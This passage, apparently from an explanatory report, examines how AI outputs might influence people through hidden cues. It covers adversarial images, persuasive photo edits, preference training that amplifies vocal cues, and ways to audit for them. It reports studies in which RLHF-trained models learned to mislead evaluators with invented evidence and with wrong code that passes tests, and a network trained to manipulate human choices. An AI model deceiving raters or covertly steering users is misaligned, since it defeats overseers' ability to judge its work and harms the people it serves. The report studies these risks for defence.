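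Perturbations from an ordinary network, at the same strength, did not move people towards the intended animal. Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the findings of Veerabadran and colleagues. Gaziv and colleagues showed one picture at a time, so participants could answer "dog" because they saw a dog. A faint hint of another category may affect a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures but make no difference when the picture itself offers a good answer. Gaziv and colleagues also aimed each perturbation at a single network, while Veerabadran and colleagues used six.

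### How well networks predict people

Anyone who designs an image with a neural network relies on the network to predict how people will respond. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argues that earlier research had exaggerated how well networks do this. It mainly criticises *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019). Most of the experiments in that earlier paper used synthetic patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a network labels with high confidence as, say, a volcano.

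In one of those experiments, people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 pictures. About 90% of participants were counted as agreeing with the network more often than chance, which required agreement on only two pictures. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would have met this threshold by guessing at random. On average, people agreed with the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment agreed on half of them.

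The choice of answers also made a large difference. When Dujmović and colleagues offered the network's label alongside three random ones, people chose it 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also suited the pictures, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, the network's "volcano" was a fluorescent orange curve, and the alternatives included "lighter" and "table lamp". With random alternatives, people had apparently been making sensible guesses from colour and shape.

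This criticism applies only partly to the later perturbation experiments, which used natural photographs. In Experiment 4, participants gave different answers about the same pair depending on the question, so a superficial feature that always favoured one picture can't explain the result. But participants still had only two pictures to choose from, and a slight tendency to choose one doesn't mean anyone would spontaneously think of a cat.

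Robust networks predict human judgements better than ordinary ones in some tests, but they also have large blind spots. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust networks would confidently disagree. One network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, which is no better than chance.

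The average agreement across the four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks being compared always gave opposite answers and a participant could agree with only one of them. The informative finding is that none of the four did clearly better than the rest. If one of them had responded to the pictures as people do, participants would have agreed with it in most of its disagreements with the other networks. People were fairly consistent with one another, and the majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's answer at least 85% of the time.

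The networks agreed with people more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on pictures made to target other networks. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore capture much of human judgement, but they are least reliable on pictures that exploit their own peculiarities. A manipulator who uses software to search for a picture that scores highly on one network may find one that works only on that network. Targeting several networks at once should help, as would testing the results on real customers.

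### Photographs edited to be chosen

A hotel that wants more bookings can more easily make visible changes to its photographs. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Persuasion* with pictures of hotels, houses, products and job candidates. They were mainly studying AI agents that shop or book on someone's behalf, so they used AI models to improve the pictures. One model compared versions of a picture and generated reasons for choosing one, another turned those reasons into editing instructions, and Google's Nano Banana carried them out. The process ran for up to 30 rounds and was supposed to keep the room or product the same.

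The researchers then asked people to choose between versions. This table gives the share of comparisons that each version won, where 50% would mean no preference:

| Optimisation method | Original | After one simple edit | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30.1% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 29.9% | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| Competitive optimisation | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

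The edits were made without using human reactions, but people strongly preferred the edited images. Most of the gain came from one basic request to make the picture more appealing, and further rounds produced a statistically significant improvement with only one of the three methods. The human experiments involved 154 people, enough to establish a difference this large.

People preferred the edited pictures for fairly obvious reasons. The hotel rooms gained warmer lighting, plants and more luxurious furniture, and the houses gained tidier gardens and a twilight sky. A guest who trusts the photograph has good reason to prefer a room with better furniture, so the edits work mostly by deceiving the guest about the room, though Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance can blur. The warmer lighting gives no information about the hotel, but it could also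 influence people without their recognising it. The experiment did not separate this influence from the effect of deception. It also showed people pictures without prices or reviews, so the effect on real bookings is probably smaller.

*Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) compared three ways of making pictures more emotionally neutral, ranging from low-level visual changes to more abstract ones. In a test with 56 people, mainly the most abstract method did this without making the pictures look worse. Another 182 people then used a social media feed, which is closer to ordinary viewing. The edited pictures seemed to affect when they disengaged from it, in a pattern similar to that produced by turning the pictures grey, though the researchers call this result exploratory. The study is still a reason not to assume that a method that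 makes an omelette slightly more cat-like could also make it more comforting.

### Pictures designed for brain responses

Researchers have also altered pictures to change the activity of chosen neurons directly, and in monkeys very small alterations have had large effects. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from small groups of neurons in the visual cortex of three macaques. Overnight, they fitted a neural network to the recordings and used it to design image changes that they judged nearly imperceptible. At one recording site, ordinary pictures had produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second. The altered pictures produced an average of 514, while activity at neighbouring sites hardly changed.

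An app could not easily do this, because the researchers had recorded from the same neurons the day before and needed a separate perturbation for each picture. The model predicted that a single pattern added to all pictures would have no net effect. The researchers measured neural activity, not what the monkeys saw or chose. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) describes the effect of targeted perturbations on human brain responses as unknown.

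In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used human brain scans to guide changes to ordinary pictures, and did not try to keep the changes small. Models trained on eight people's scans predict how strongly a chosen brain region would respond to a picture. The system adjusts a compressed description of the picture to raise or lower that prediction, and an image generator turns the adjusted description into a new picture. The researchers targeted the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and showed the new pictures, along with natural photographs, to six new people in a scanner.

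The pictures designed to raise the amygdala's response did so, compared with the neutral photographs they started from. Those designed to lower it had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.088). The designed pictures also did no better than the most effective natural photographs (p = 0.87), because the system had mostly produced faces with strong expressions, such as the open-mouthed smiles that advertisers already use. The pictures meant to lower the response showed buildings and vehicles. The experiment had only six participants, too few to show much about how people differ, and a stronger amygdala response is not enough to tell what someone feels, let alone what they will choose.

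### What a picture generator might learn

An image model trained to increase hotel bookings would probably learn to add warm lighting and smiling receptionists long before it learned to add invisible patterns, because visible edits have much larger effects. They are also more likely to survive when a website shrinks and recompresses its photographs, which may erase changes of one or two levels per pixel but will not remove a vase of flowers.

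Faint patterns are more likely to matter when someone has to choose between two almost identical pictures. Customers rarely face that choice, but raters do when companies ask them to compare two outputs from the same image model. If raters chose the picture with the faint pattern in 52% of such comparisons, none of them would notice. But over 100,000 comparisons, chance would typically shift that share by only about 0.16 percentage points, so a reward model trained on the raters' choices could in principle learn to favour the pattern.

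## Human raters scoring a model's speech and video

Raters who compare nearly identical pictures can pass on a preference that none of them notices, and the same could happen when they compare recordings of a voice or clips of an avatar. Nobody can easily write down a rule for what makes an assistant sound good, so companies ask people which of two versions they prefer and train the model on the answers. The raters' reactions could therefore create a hidden cue, even though the raters are the people best placed to catch it.

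### How choices become a score

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Applied to the hotel assistant, it works like this:

1. The assistant produces two spoken answers to the same request.
2. A rater listens to both and chooses the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, the company trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict what raters chose.
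4. The company trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction is:

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If responses A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.2 raises that to 55%. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish how good an answer is, whether raters approve of it, and whether the reward model predicts that they will. The assistant learns directly only from the reward model's prediction.

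### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

A simple model splits a rating into three parts:

rating = quality + b × cue + noise

Here the cue is 1 if the assistant's voice rises on the second hotel's name and 0 if it doesn't. The number b is how much the rise adds to the average rater's score. Noise covers anything that affects only one rater on one occasion, such as a bad mood or a passing lorry.

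Suppose b is 0.2 points and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise hides the cue's effect in any one person's rating. Averaging the ratings of n people divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so 100 raters reduce it to 0.1 points and 10,000 raters to 0.01. But the cue still adds 0.2 points to the average, however many raters the company hires.

b is the raters' average reaction, so if half of them liked the rise and the other half disliked it equally, b would be zero. A varied group of raters therefore helps against cues that divide people, but not against a cue that most people respond to the same way, as they might to a warm voice.

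The same problem arises when raters compare answers instead of scoring them. Suppose the cue raises an answer's chance of beating an equally good rival from 50% to 55%. A rater who judges 20 such pairs will choose the answer with the cue 11 times on average, instead of 10. She can't detect the cue's effect from this, because a rater with no preference would choose that answer at least 11 times in 41% of sets of 20 pairs. But across 10,000 comparisons, the answer with the cue wins about 5,500 times instead of 5,000. The standard error is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so the surplus of 500 is ten standard errors, and the reward model can learn to favor the cue.

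Far fewer comparisons would give a hint of the effect. With 400, the surplus is already two standard errors. An effect as small as the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured with their faintest image perturbations would need 2,500 comparisons to reach two standard errors.

These figures assume that the two answers in every pair differ in the cue. If only one pair in ten does, the company needs ten times as many comparisons. The reward model also has to receive the audio to learn to reward a rise in pitch. If it receives only a transcript, it might still learn to reward words that tend to accompany the rise.

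Training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the assistant. Companies usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. For two equally good answers, and if training works perfectly, the result is:

odds of the cue after training = odds before training × e^(score gain ÷ β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the voice rises in 10% of answers before training (odds of 1 to 9), and that the reward model has learned to score those answers 0.2 higher. With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), training multiplies the odds by about 55, and the voice then rises in 86% of answers. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.2), the share reaches only 23%. Training can't amplify a cue that the model never produces, because multiplying odds of zero still gives zero. Pitch, pauses and smiles already vary from one answer to the next, so training is more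 likely to amplify them than a word hidden in a single frame.

### What training for approval has produced

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training teaches a model to win approval without deserving it. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether the model had produced it before or after the training.

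Wen and colleagues trained the answering model with one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programs. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because evaluators tended to check programs with tests like these.

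Training barely improved the share of correct outputs, but evaluators approved of more of them and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
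| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators chose between two answers and were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The researchers hadn't told the models to mislead anyone. After training, the answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators were still making an effort. They earned more for correct judgements, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong ones misled people far less often.

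The programming results also give a rough idea of how much error raters share. Evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If evaluators agreed only because they recognised correct programs, the second figure would be √0.63, or about 0.79. They must therefore have made many of the same mistakes. Averaging the verdicts of an unlimited number of such evaluators would raise the correlation with correctness only to about:

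0.49 ÷ √0.63 ≈ 0.62

The formula is approximate for yes-or-no verdicts, but the gap is too large to blame on that.

These experiments used only text and code, and small models with seven billion parameters. The time limit also mattered, because evaluators had three minutes to judge passages that take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. But a patient reader could have found everything misleading in the text, so this was ordinary deception, not influence through a cue below awareness.

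*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) took a similar approach, with manipulation as the explicit aim. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. A neural network first learned to imitate 484 earlier players. A second network then trained against this imitation, learning when to assign rewards so that players would favour one square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. When it played against 157 new people, they chose the target square 70% of the time. It did this mainly by assigning rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it.

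The same method worked in two other games. In one, people had to press a key for common signals but not for rare ones. The network raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only when the rare signals appeared, without any information about the individual player. In the other, an investment game, the network repaid people generously at first and then kept more of their money. When the researchers instead gave it the goal of equal outcomes, it narrowed the gap between the two sides.

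Training on an accurate model of people made a network better at influencing choices. In simulations, a network trained on a model that imitated human players pushed that model towards the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a network trained on a textbook learning algorithm. A reward model trained on raters' judgments is also a model of human reactions, so it could give an assistant a similar advantage. However, the players could see every face and signal, and the experiments measured their choices, not their awareness.

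Neither experiment shows preference training producing a cue below awareness. To show this, researchers would have to train a speech or video model on raters' choices and find a cue that became more common. They would also have to show that the cue had changed raters' choices and that raters had missed either the cue or its effect on them. The arithmetic and these two experiments make such a result plausible but don't indicate how often it would happen.

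### Whether raters know what moved them

A company that asks raters to explain their choices, so that it can discard those made for bad reasons, may not learn the real reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't give them. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

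Raters who see two clips side by side may have a similar bias toward one side, but a company can turn it into noise by swapping the sides at random. Swapping doesn't help with a bias toward warm voices, because the voice moves with the clip.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon". Such pairs raised from 10% to 20% the share of students who later gave a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers with reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". About half of those who gave the related answer would have given it anyway, and their reasons may have been true, which weakens the evidence that students missed the pairs' influence.

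In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment that is closer to rating an avatar. They filmed two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold in the other. Most people who saw the friendly version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his accent and appearance had made them dislike him. If a company asks raters to score accuracy and tone separately, the tone may still affect the accuracy scores, although the experiment did not test this.

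Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, and that their own predictions were no better than the participants' explanations. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be harmless had one. A developer who tries to list in advance every vocal cue that might sway raters could be wrong in the same ways.

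*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that demand effects undermine their data. For example, a shopper who suspects that position mattered might deny it because it sounds foolish.

Research on choice blindness seemed to support Nisbett and Wilson. In the original experiment, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants reported only 13% of the swaps, and often gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

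In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that people notice more swaps than they mention. They ran two computer experiments, with 8 swaps in 30 trials, and afterwards asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. With colour photographs, 41 people mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time and caught 92% when those they picked out later were included. With black-and-white photographs of faces, 23 people mentioned 60% and caught 72%. Their pupils also widened more after swaps than after unaltered choices, even when they said nothing.

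The evidence from the colour photographs is strong, because people later picked out 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked only 3% of the others. With the faces, they picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned. Wider pupils might also reflect a reaction without awareness, though Grassi and colleagues think this unlikely. Everyone who answered claimed afterwards to have noticed swaps, but the researchers had already told them about the manipulation.

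The reasons people stayed silent may matter more to a company that employs raters than the exact percentages. Ten people never mentioned a swap of the colour photographs. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. A rater who hears an odd rise in pitch might likewise assume the company wanted it, and explain her choice by praising the hotel's location. A button marked "something seems odd" would make it easier to report such cues, but only the ones raters notice.

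More recent evidence suggests that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson believed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine attributes in a table. Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

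About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high when these people were excluded. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated that person's weights less accurately than the person did. People therefore seem to know something about their own reasons that they don't learn from watching their own behavior.

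This was a favourable test because participants could see in the table how the options differed, and they were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that nobody lists for them. The woman booking a hotel could probably say correctly that location mattered more to her than price, and still be wrong about how the assistant's voice affected her. Raters have the same difficulty unless the company lists the voice as a possible influence.

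### Detecting synthetic speech

Raters usually know that an assistant's voice is synthetic, but experiments on whether people can detect synthetic speech give an idea of how well they notice small acoustic details. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 native English speakers in the United States listened to 20 clips. Five were real, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed the two. Listeners could replay each clip as often as they liked and marked any part that sounded artificial. Their marks covered:

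| Type of speech | Share marked as artificial |
|---|---|
| Real clips | 3.6% |
| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% |
| Real parts of mixed clips | 11.4% |
| Synthetic parts of mixed clips | 29.3% |

Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the result for fully synthetic speech as below chance. This makes listeners sound worse than they were, because a cautious listener marks very little speech, real or synthetic. Treating 8.3% as the hit rate and 3.6% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.4, which is poor but above zero. For the mixed clips, d′ is about 0.7. The scoring also penalised people who suspected a whole clip but placed only one mark, because that mark counted for about half a second, or 5% of a ten-second clip. When the researchers pooled everyone's marks, all five fully synthetic clips came out as partly synthetic.

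Listeners also rated the quality of each clip, and the difference was much clearer in these ratings. Fully synthetic clips scored 1.15 points lower than real ones on a five-point scale. Erscoi and Kinnunen interpret this as a sign that people pick up differences they can't turn into a decision. The contrast may be less striking than it looks, because one rating question asked whether the voice sounded mechanical, which gave listeners a way to report suspicion. Still, the result is a warning for preference training, because reward models learn from ratings like these, which can contain information about a sound that the raters did not point out.

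### Helping raters notice

Telling people to be suspicious does not seem to help much. Erscoi and Kinnunen told some listeners that a hostile group was targeting the users of a platform, and others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. The framing made no reliable difference to how much synthetic speech the listeners found. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports a similar result for eyewitness-style identification decisions. Warnings helped people notice sooner that their choices had been swapped, but did not increase the share of swaps they noticed. Across all conditions, the 119 participants detected 19% of the swaps at the time and 61% at some point.

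More specific prompts may work better, as the four pictures did in the Brussels walking experiment. But training people to spot micro-expressions did not make them better at detecting lies, so a rater who notices a cue may still judge incorrectly. A company must also know about a cue before it can describe it to raters. A rater who knows that pitch might sway her has to guess how much to correct for it. If she overcorrects, b becomes negative, and the model learns to avoid a harmless tone.

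Slow playback can reveal brief facial expressions, but it takes much more time. Playing both 30-second answers in 10,000 comparisons takes about 167 hours at normal speed and 667 hours at quarter speed. Slow playback can also change raters' impressions of a speaker, because it slows speech and lengthens pauses. It is therefore better for inspecting a sample of answers than for collecting preferences. Extra time with a recording is not enough by itself, since unlimited replay did not make Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners good at finding synthetic speech.

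The opposite approach is to remove vocal cues by having raters read transcripts. A company could give the same pairs of answers to two groups, one reading and the other listening. If an answer wins 50% of comparisons in text and 55% in audio, the delivery accounts for the extra five points. The comparison can't show whether the delivery was clearer, more pleasant or subtly misleading, and some of these are legitimate reasons to prefer a voice assistant's answer. Transcripts also don't protect raters from misleading words, which fooled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study.

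The company could also have a second AI model, often called a critic, comment on each answer before the rater decides. If the critic receives the audio, it might point out that the voice rises at each mention of the second hotel. The rater would still have to decide whether that was normal emphasis. If the company trains the critic on whether raters like its comments, the critic could learn to make persuasive comments instead of accurate ones. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have mostly not tested this kind of assistance on subtle, misleading errors.

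Methods that detect deliberate deception may also miss the accidental kind. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognising when a model that other researchers had sabotaged was writing flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs that had become misleading through ordinary training.

When a company can check an answer directly, it doesn't have to rely on a rater's approval. It can reward the assistant for finding a hotel within the woman's budget and close to where she wants to stay, whether or not the rater enjoyed listening. This approach follows from Wen and colleagues' results from rewarding correctness, but it doesn't score the voice itself.

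### Developers' own tests

A safety test can detect non-verbal influence only if it measures the model's delivery or people's response to it. Graders who read the model's answers as text, as they may in OpenAI's transcript-based evaluations of GPT-Live, can't hear a persuasive tone. Testing whether users can make the model produce forbidden content also doesn't measure whether its voice influences users who ask ordinary questions.

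A developer could have the model read the same sentences before and after preference training, with the hotels in both orders, and publish how its pitch, pace and pauses changed. In the earlier example, the share of answers with a rising voice went from 10% to 86%. A hundred recordings from each version would reveal a change that large, even if every rater had missed it. To find out whether the rising voice affects bookings, the developer would then need a controlled trial in which people hear the same words delivered in different ways.

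## Instruments and randomised trials as checks on outputs

Broadcasters already check video for flashing that can trigger seizures, a hazard that neither viewers nor raters can judge by watching. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television showed large areas of red and blue alternating 12 times a second. The sequence lasted six seconds, according to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, report that 685 children went to hospital, and that more people sought medical help after news programmes showed the clip again that evening. An official report found that over 10% of viewers had symptoms, including headache and dizziness.

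About 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights or certain patterns can trigger seizures. Some don't know they are at risk until they have one. People can't reliably protect themselves by looking away, because they take at least 160 milliseconds to react, and by then a video at 60 frames a second has shown nine frames. Raters would not help much either, because a panel of 100 would have only about a 2.5% chance of including anyone with the condition, and that person would have to risk a seizure to test the clip.

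### How software checks for flashes

Britain introduced limits on flashing after a 1993 noodle advertisement caused seizures in at least three people. After the Pokémon broadcast, Japan adopted its own limits, and guidelines began to cover red flashes. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes an international version, ITU's *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023). For ordinary video, software can apply its main rule in four steps:

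1. Convert each pixel's value into the brightness it would have on a standard screen, where white is 200 candelas per square metre.
2. Compare successive frames and mark every area that becomes at least 20 candelas per square metre brighter or darker, provided that the darker of the two images is below 160. Also mark any change to or from a deep red.
3. Count each pair of opposite changes, such as a rise and then a fall, as one flash.
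4. Raise an alarm if more than three flashes occur within a second and together cover more than a quarter of the screen.

Two other guidelines define deep red as a colour in which red makes up at least 80% of the total red, green and blue light. The Pokémon sequence would easily fail because it flashed at four times the permitted rate, its two colours differed by 25 candelas per square metre, and one of them was red.

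The commercial program HardingFPA has run such checks since 2001. Before that, a person might need 30 to 60 minutes to check one minute of suspicious video frame by frame.

Jordan and Vanderheiden model how well the limits work. Of the people who would react to the worst possible flicker on a large television, 7% would still be at risk if flashes met only the brightness limit, and 39% if they met only the size limit. If a programme met all the limits, 0.1% would be at risk. The model treats the limits as independent and multiplies the risks, which implies about 4% for the flash-rate limit alone. Researchers have little evidence on whether independence is a fair assumption. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, 2022) gives a more cautious estimate that avoiding dangerous flashes and patterns protects at least two-thirds of people with epilepsy. It also cites a Japanese study suggesting that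 the rules reduced the number of people who had a first seizure while watching television, though other changes, such as better screens, could also have reduced that number.

Even a good test doesn't help if nobody runs it. Between 2005 and 2021 the British regulator found 30 broadcasts that exceeded its flash limits, and viewers' complaints prompted 80% of those cases. The limits also assume a standard screen, and a flash of 20 candelas per square metre on that screen reaches about 50 on a screen two and a half times as bright.

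AI video generators can produce dangerous flashes too. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them with requests for harmful videos and judged all seven unsafe in a category that includes flashes likely to trigger seizures. But the judge was GPT-4o, which saw only ten frames from each clip of up to ten seconds. If the frames were exactly a second apart, a screen alternating between red and blue 12 times a second would be the same colour in all of them. A flash analyser that checks every frame would be a much better judge.

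### Which other cues an instrument can check

Flash testing works because researchers know which feature causes harm and roughly how much of it is dangerous, and software can measure that feature. Images hidden in single frames are nearly as easy to regulate. Nobody knows how much they influence people, but ordinary videos don't need them, so a video service could forbid them.

Software can also measure pitch, pace and the width of a smile, but no one knows at what level they become harmful. In the Mandarin experiment, the friendly voice was lower in pitch than the authoritative one but had less effect on choices. A limit on low pitch would therefore have flagged the less influential voice, and it would also rule out most male voices.

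A more sensible rule would limit differences in how the assistant presents the options. On average, it should name each hotel with about the same pitch, pace and smile. An auditor can check this without knowing how large a difference in pitch it takes to sway someone.

The hardest cues to check are combinations of ordinary features, such as a short pause followed by a warmer tone and a slight tilt of the head. Twenty features with three levels each produce almost 3.5 billion combinations. No auditor could list the harmful ones in advance, and measuring each feature separately could miss them.

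Software might still detect that something in the delivery depends on the hotel. Suppose an auditor picks one of the two hotels at random for each recording, tells the assistant that this hotel pays a commission, and has it read the same script. The auditor then cuts out the hotels' names and trains a program to guess from the remaining sound which hotel was paying. If the program is right about 600 times in 1,000 new recordings, the assistant's delivery almost certainly depends on the commission, because random guessing would rarely get more than about 530 right. The auditor would not need to know which features of the delivery differed, but the test would not show whether customers respond to them.

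### Testing whether people notice a change

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a ready-made test of whether people notice changes to images. It is designed for images altered to fool image-recognition networks, with no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. An alteration might recolour a wall, for instance.

Participants must first pass a test for colour blindness and show that they understand the task. They then rate 106 images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty of the images are untouched photographs, 50 are altered, and six are attention checks. A study needs 50 people for about 18 minutes each and costs about £215, including payments to people who fail the checks.

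SCOOTER uses an equivalence test to check whether altered images look like real ones. Altered images pass only if the data rule out an average difference of more than 0.2 points in either direction. An ordinary test cannot establish that the images look alike by failing to find a difference, because the study may have been too small to detect one. If the estimated difference is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, and the images pass. With a standard error of 0.15, it runs from about −0.20 to 0.30, and they fail. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

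Fazlija and colleagues tested six methods of altering images on 346 people, and none was imperceptible. Even for the method that was hardest to spot, ratings averaged 0.59 for real photographs and −0.52 for altered ones, more than five times the difference the test allowed. For the easiest, the averages were 1.03 and −1.69. Earlier papers had described such changes as imperceptible, usually without adequate tests on people. Automated measures of image quality were misleading, and their combined score ranked the most obvious method best.

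Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a substitute for participants, which would cost around $5 for about 3,000 images. It recognised 95% of the images altered by the most obvious method but only 29% of those altered by the subtlest, which an auditor would most need it to catch. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better.

These six methods had to fool a network trained to resist attack, which may have required unusually large changes. In the survey from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people each judged 50 photographs of birds. They mostly missed smaller changes of one or two levels per pixel value (ε = 1 or 2), but a majority detected changes of four levels.

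In both studies, participants knew that some images were altered and were looking for the changes. Someone choosing a hotel has no reason to look, so she is unlikely to notice a change that participants missed and may also miss one that they spotted. An image isn't safe just because participants can't spot the change, since a manipulator would also want changes that nobody notices.

### Giving the model fewer ways to influence people

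A company can remove many cues without identifying them by limiting what the model controls. For example, the assistant could write its answer as text and a separate speech program could read it in a fixed, neutral voice. The model could then raise the pitch on the second hotel's name only if it found a way to do so through the text. Many speech programs pause at commas, so a model trained on bookings might learn to slow the voice with punctuation.

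A fixed voice doesn't prevent persuasive wording. It also makes the assistant less useful, because the assistant can't sound sympathetic when a customer's flight is cancelled or stress the word "not" in "not refundable". A badly chosen voice can be hard to understand, as listeners found with the older synthetic voice in the meal experiment. No voice is completely neutral, because every voice has some pitch and accent, but a fixed one is at least the same for both hotels.

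An avatar could likewise have a standard face with a few expressions that do not depend on the user or the hotel. This would prevent copying and well-timed smiles. One drawback might be lower trust, because viewers in the video-call experiments had less trust in speakers who appeared as avatars. But those avatars represented real people, so the effect could differ for an assistant that everyone knows is artificial.

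The usual method for images is to shrink, blur or compress them. Fazlija and colleagues note that such processing can smooth out small malicious changes, but this matters mostly for networks. The effect on people may be reduced less. Suppose a perturbation raises or lowers each pixel value by two levels, and a website shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height. Each new pixel is then roughly the average of 16 old ones. If the changes are randomly up or down, they mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 2 ÷ √16 = 0.5 levels, but if all 16 go the same way, the full two levels remain. People seem to respond most to perturbations that follow the outlines of objects, and those are more likely to change neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the effect on people remains after compression.

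Researchers have used human viewers to test filters for flashing video. The ITU suggests that a television could reduce brightness changes at 10 cycles a second or faster by at least 20 decibels, to about a tenth of their original size. Stronger filters blur movement more. Such a filter would also smear a word hidden in one frame across neighbouring frames, making it fainter but keeping it on screen longer.

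Another approach is to change the colours. Neuroscience for Kids' *New TV Filter Battles Pokemon Seizures* reports that recoloured Pokémon scenes caused seizures in 8.7% of trials on an older television and 4.3% on one that refreshed twice as fast. Fisher describes the outcome as abnormal brain responses, which need not involve a seizure. Fisher also says that the filter left the content of the pictures largely intact and that such filters have not come into wide use.

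Filtering is less effective if the model can learn to get around it. A model trained on customers' reactions to compressed pictures would learn to favour whichever changes survive compression.

### Comparing what people decide

To find out whether a cue changes what people do, a company has to run a randomised trial. The company randomly assigns users to a version of the assistant with or without the cue, then compares how many in each group book the second hotel. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in budget, taste and everything else, so any difference too large to be chance is due to the cue.

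The trial should compare bookings instead of asking people whether the voice influenced them, since they may not know. Adding more raters does not correct for a bias they all share, but in a trial the same bias would show up as a difference in bookings.

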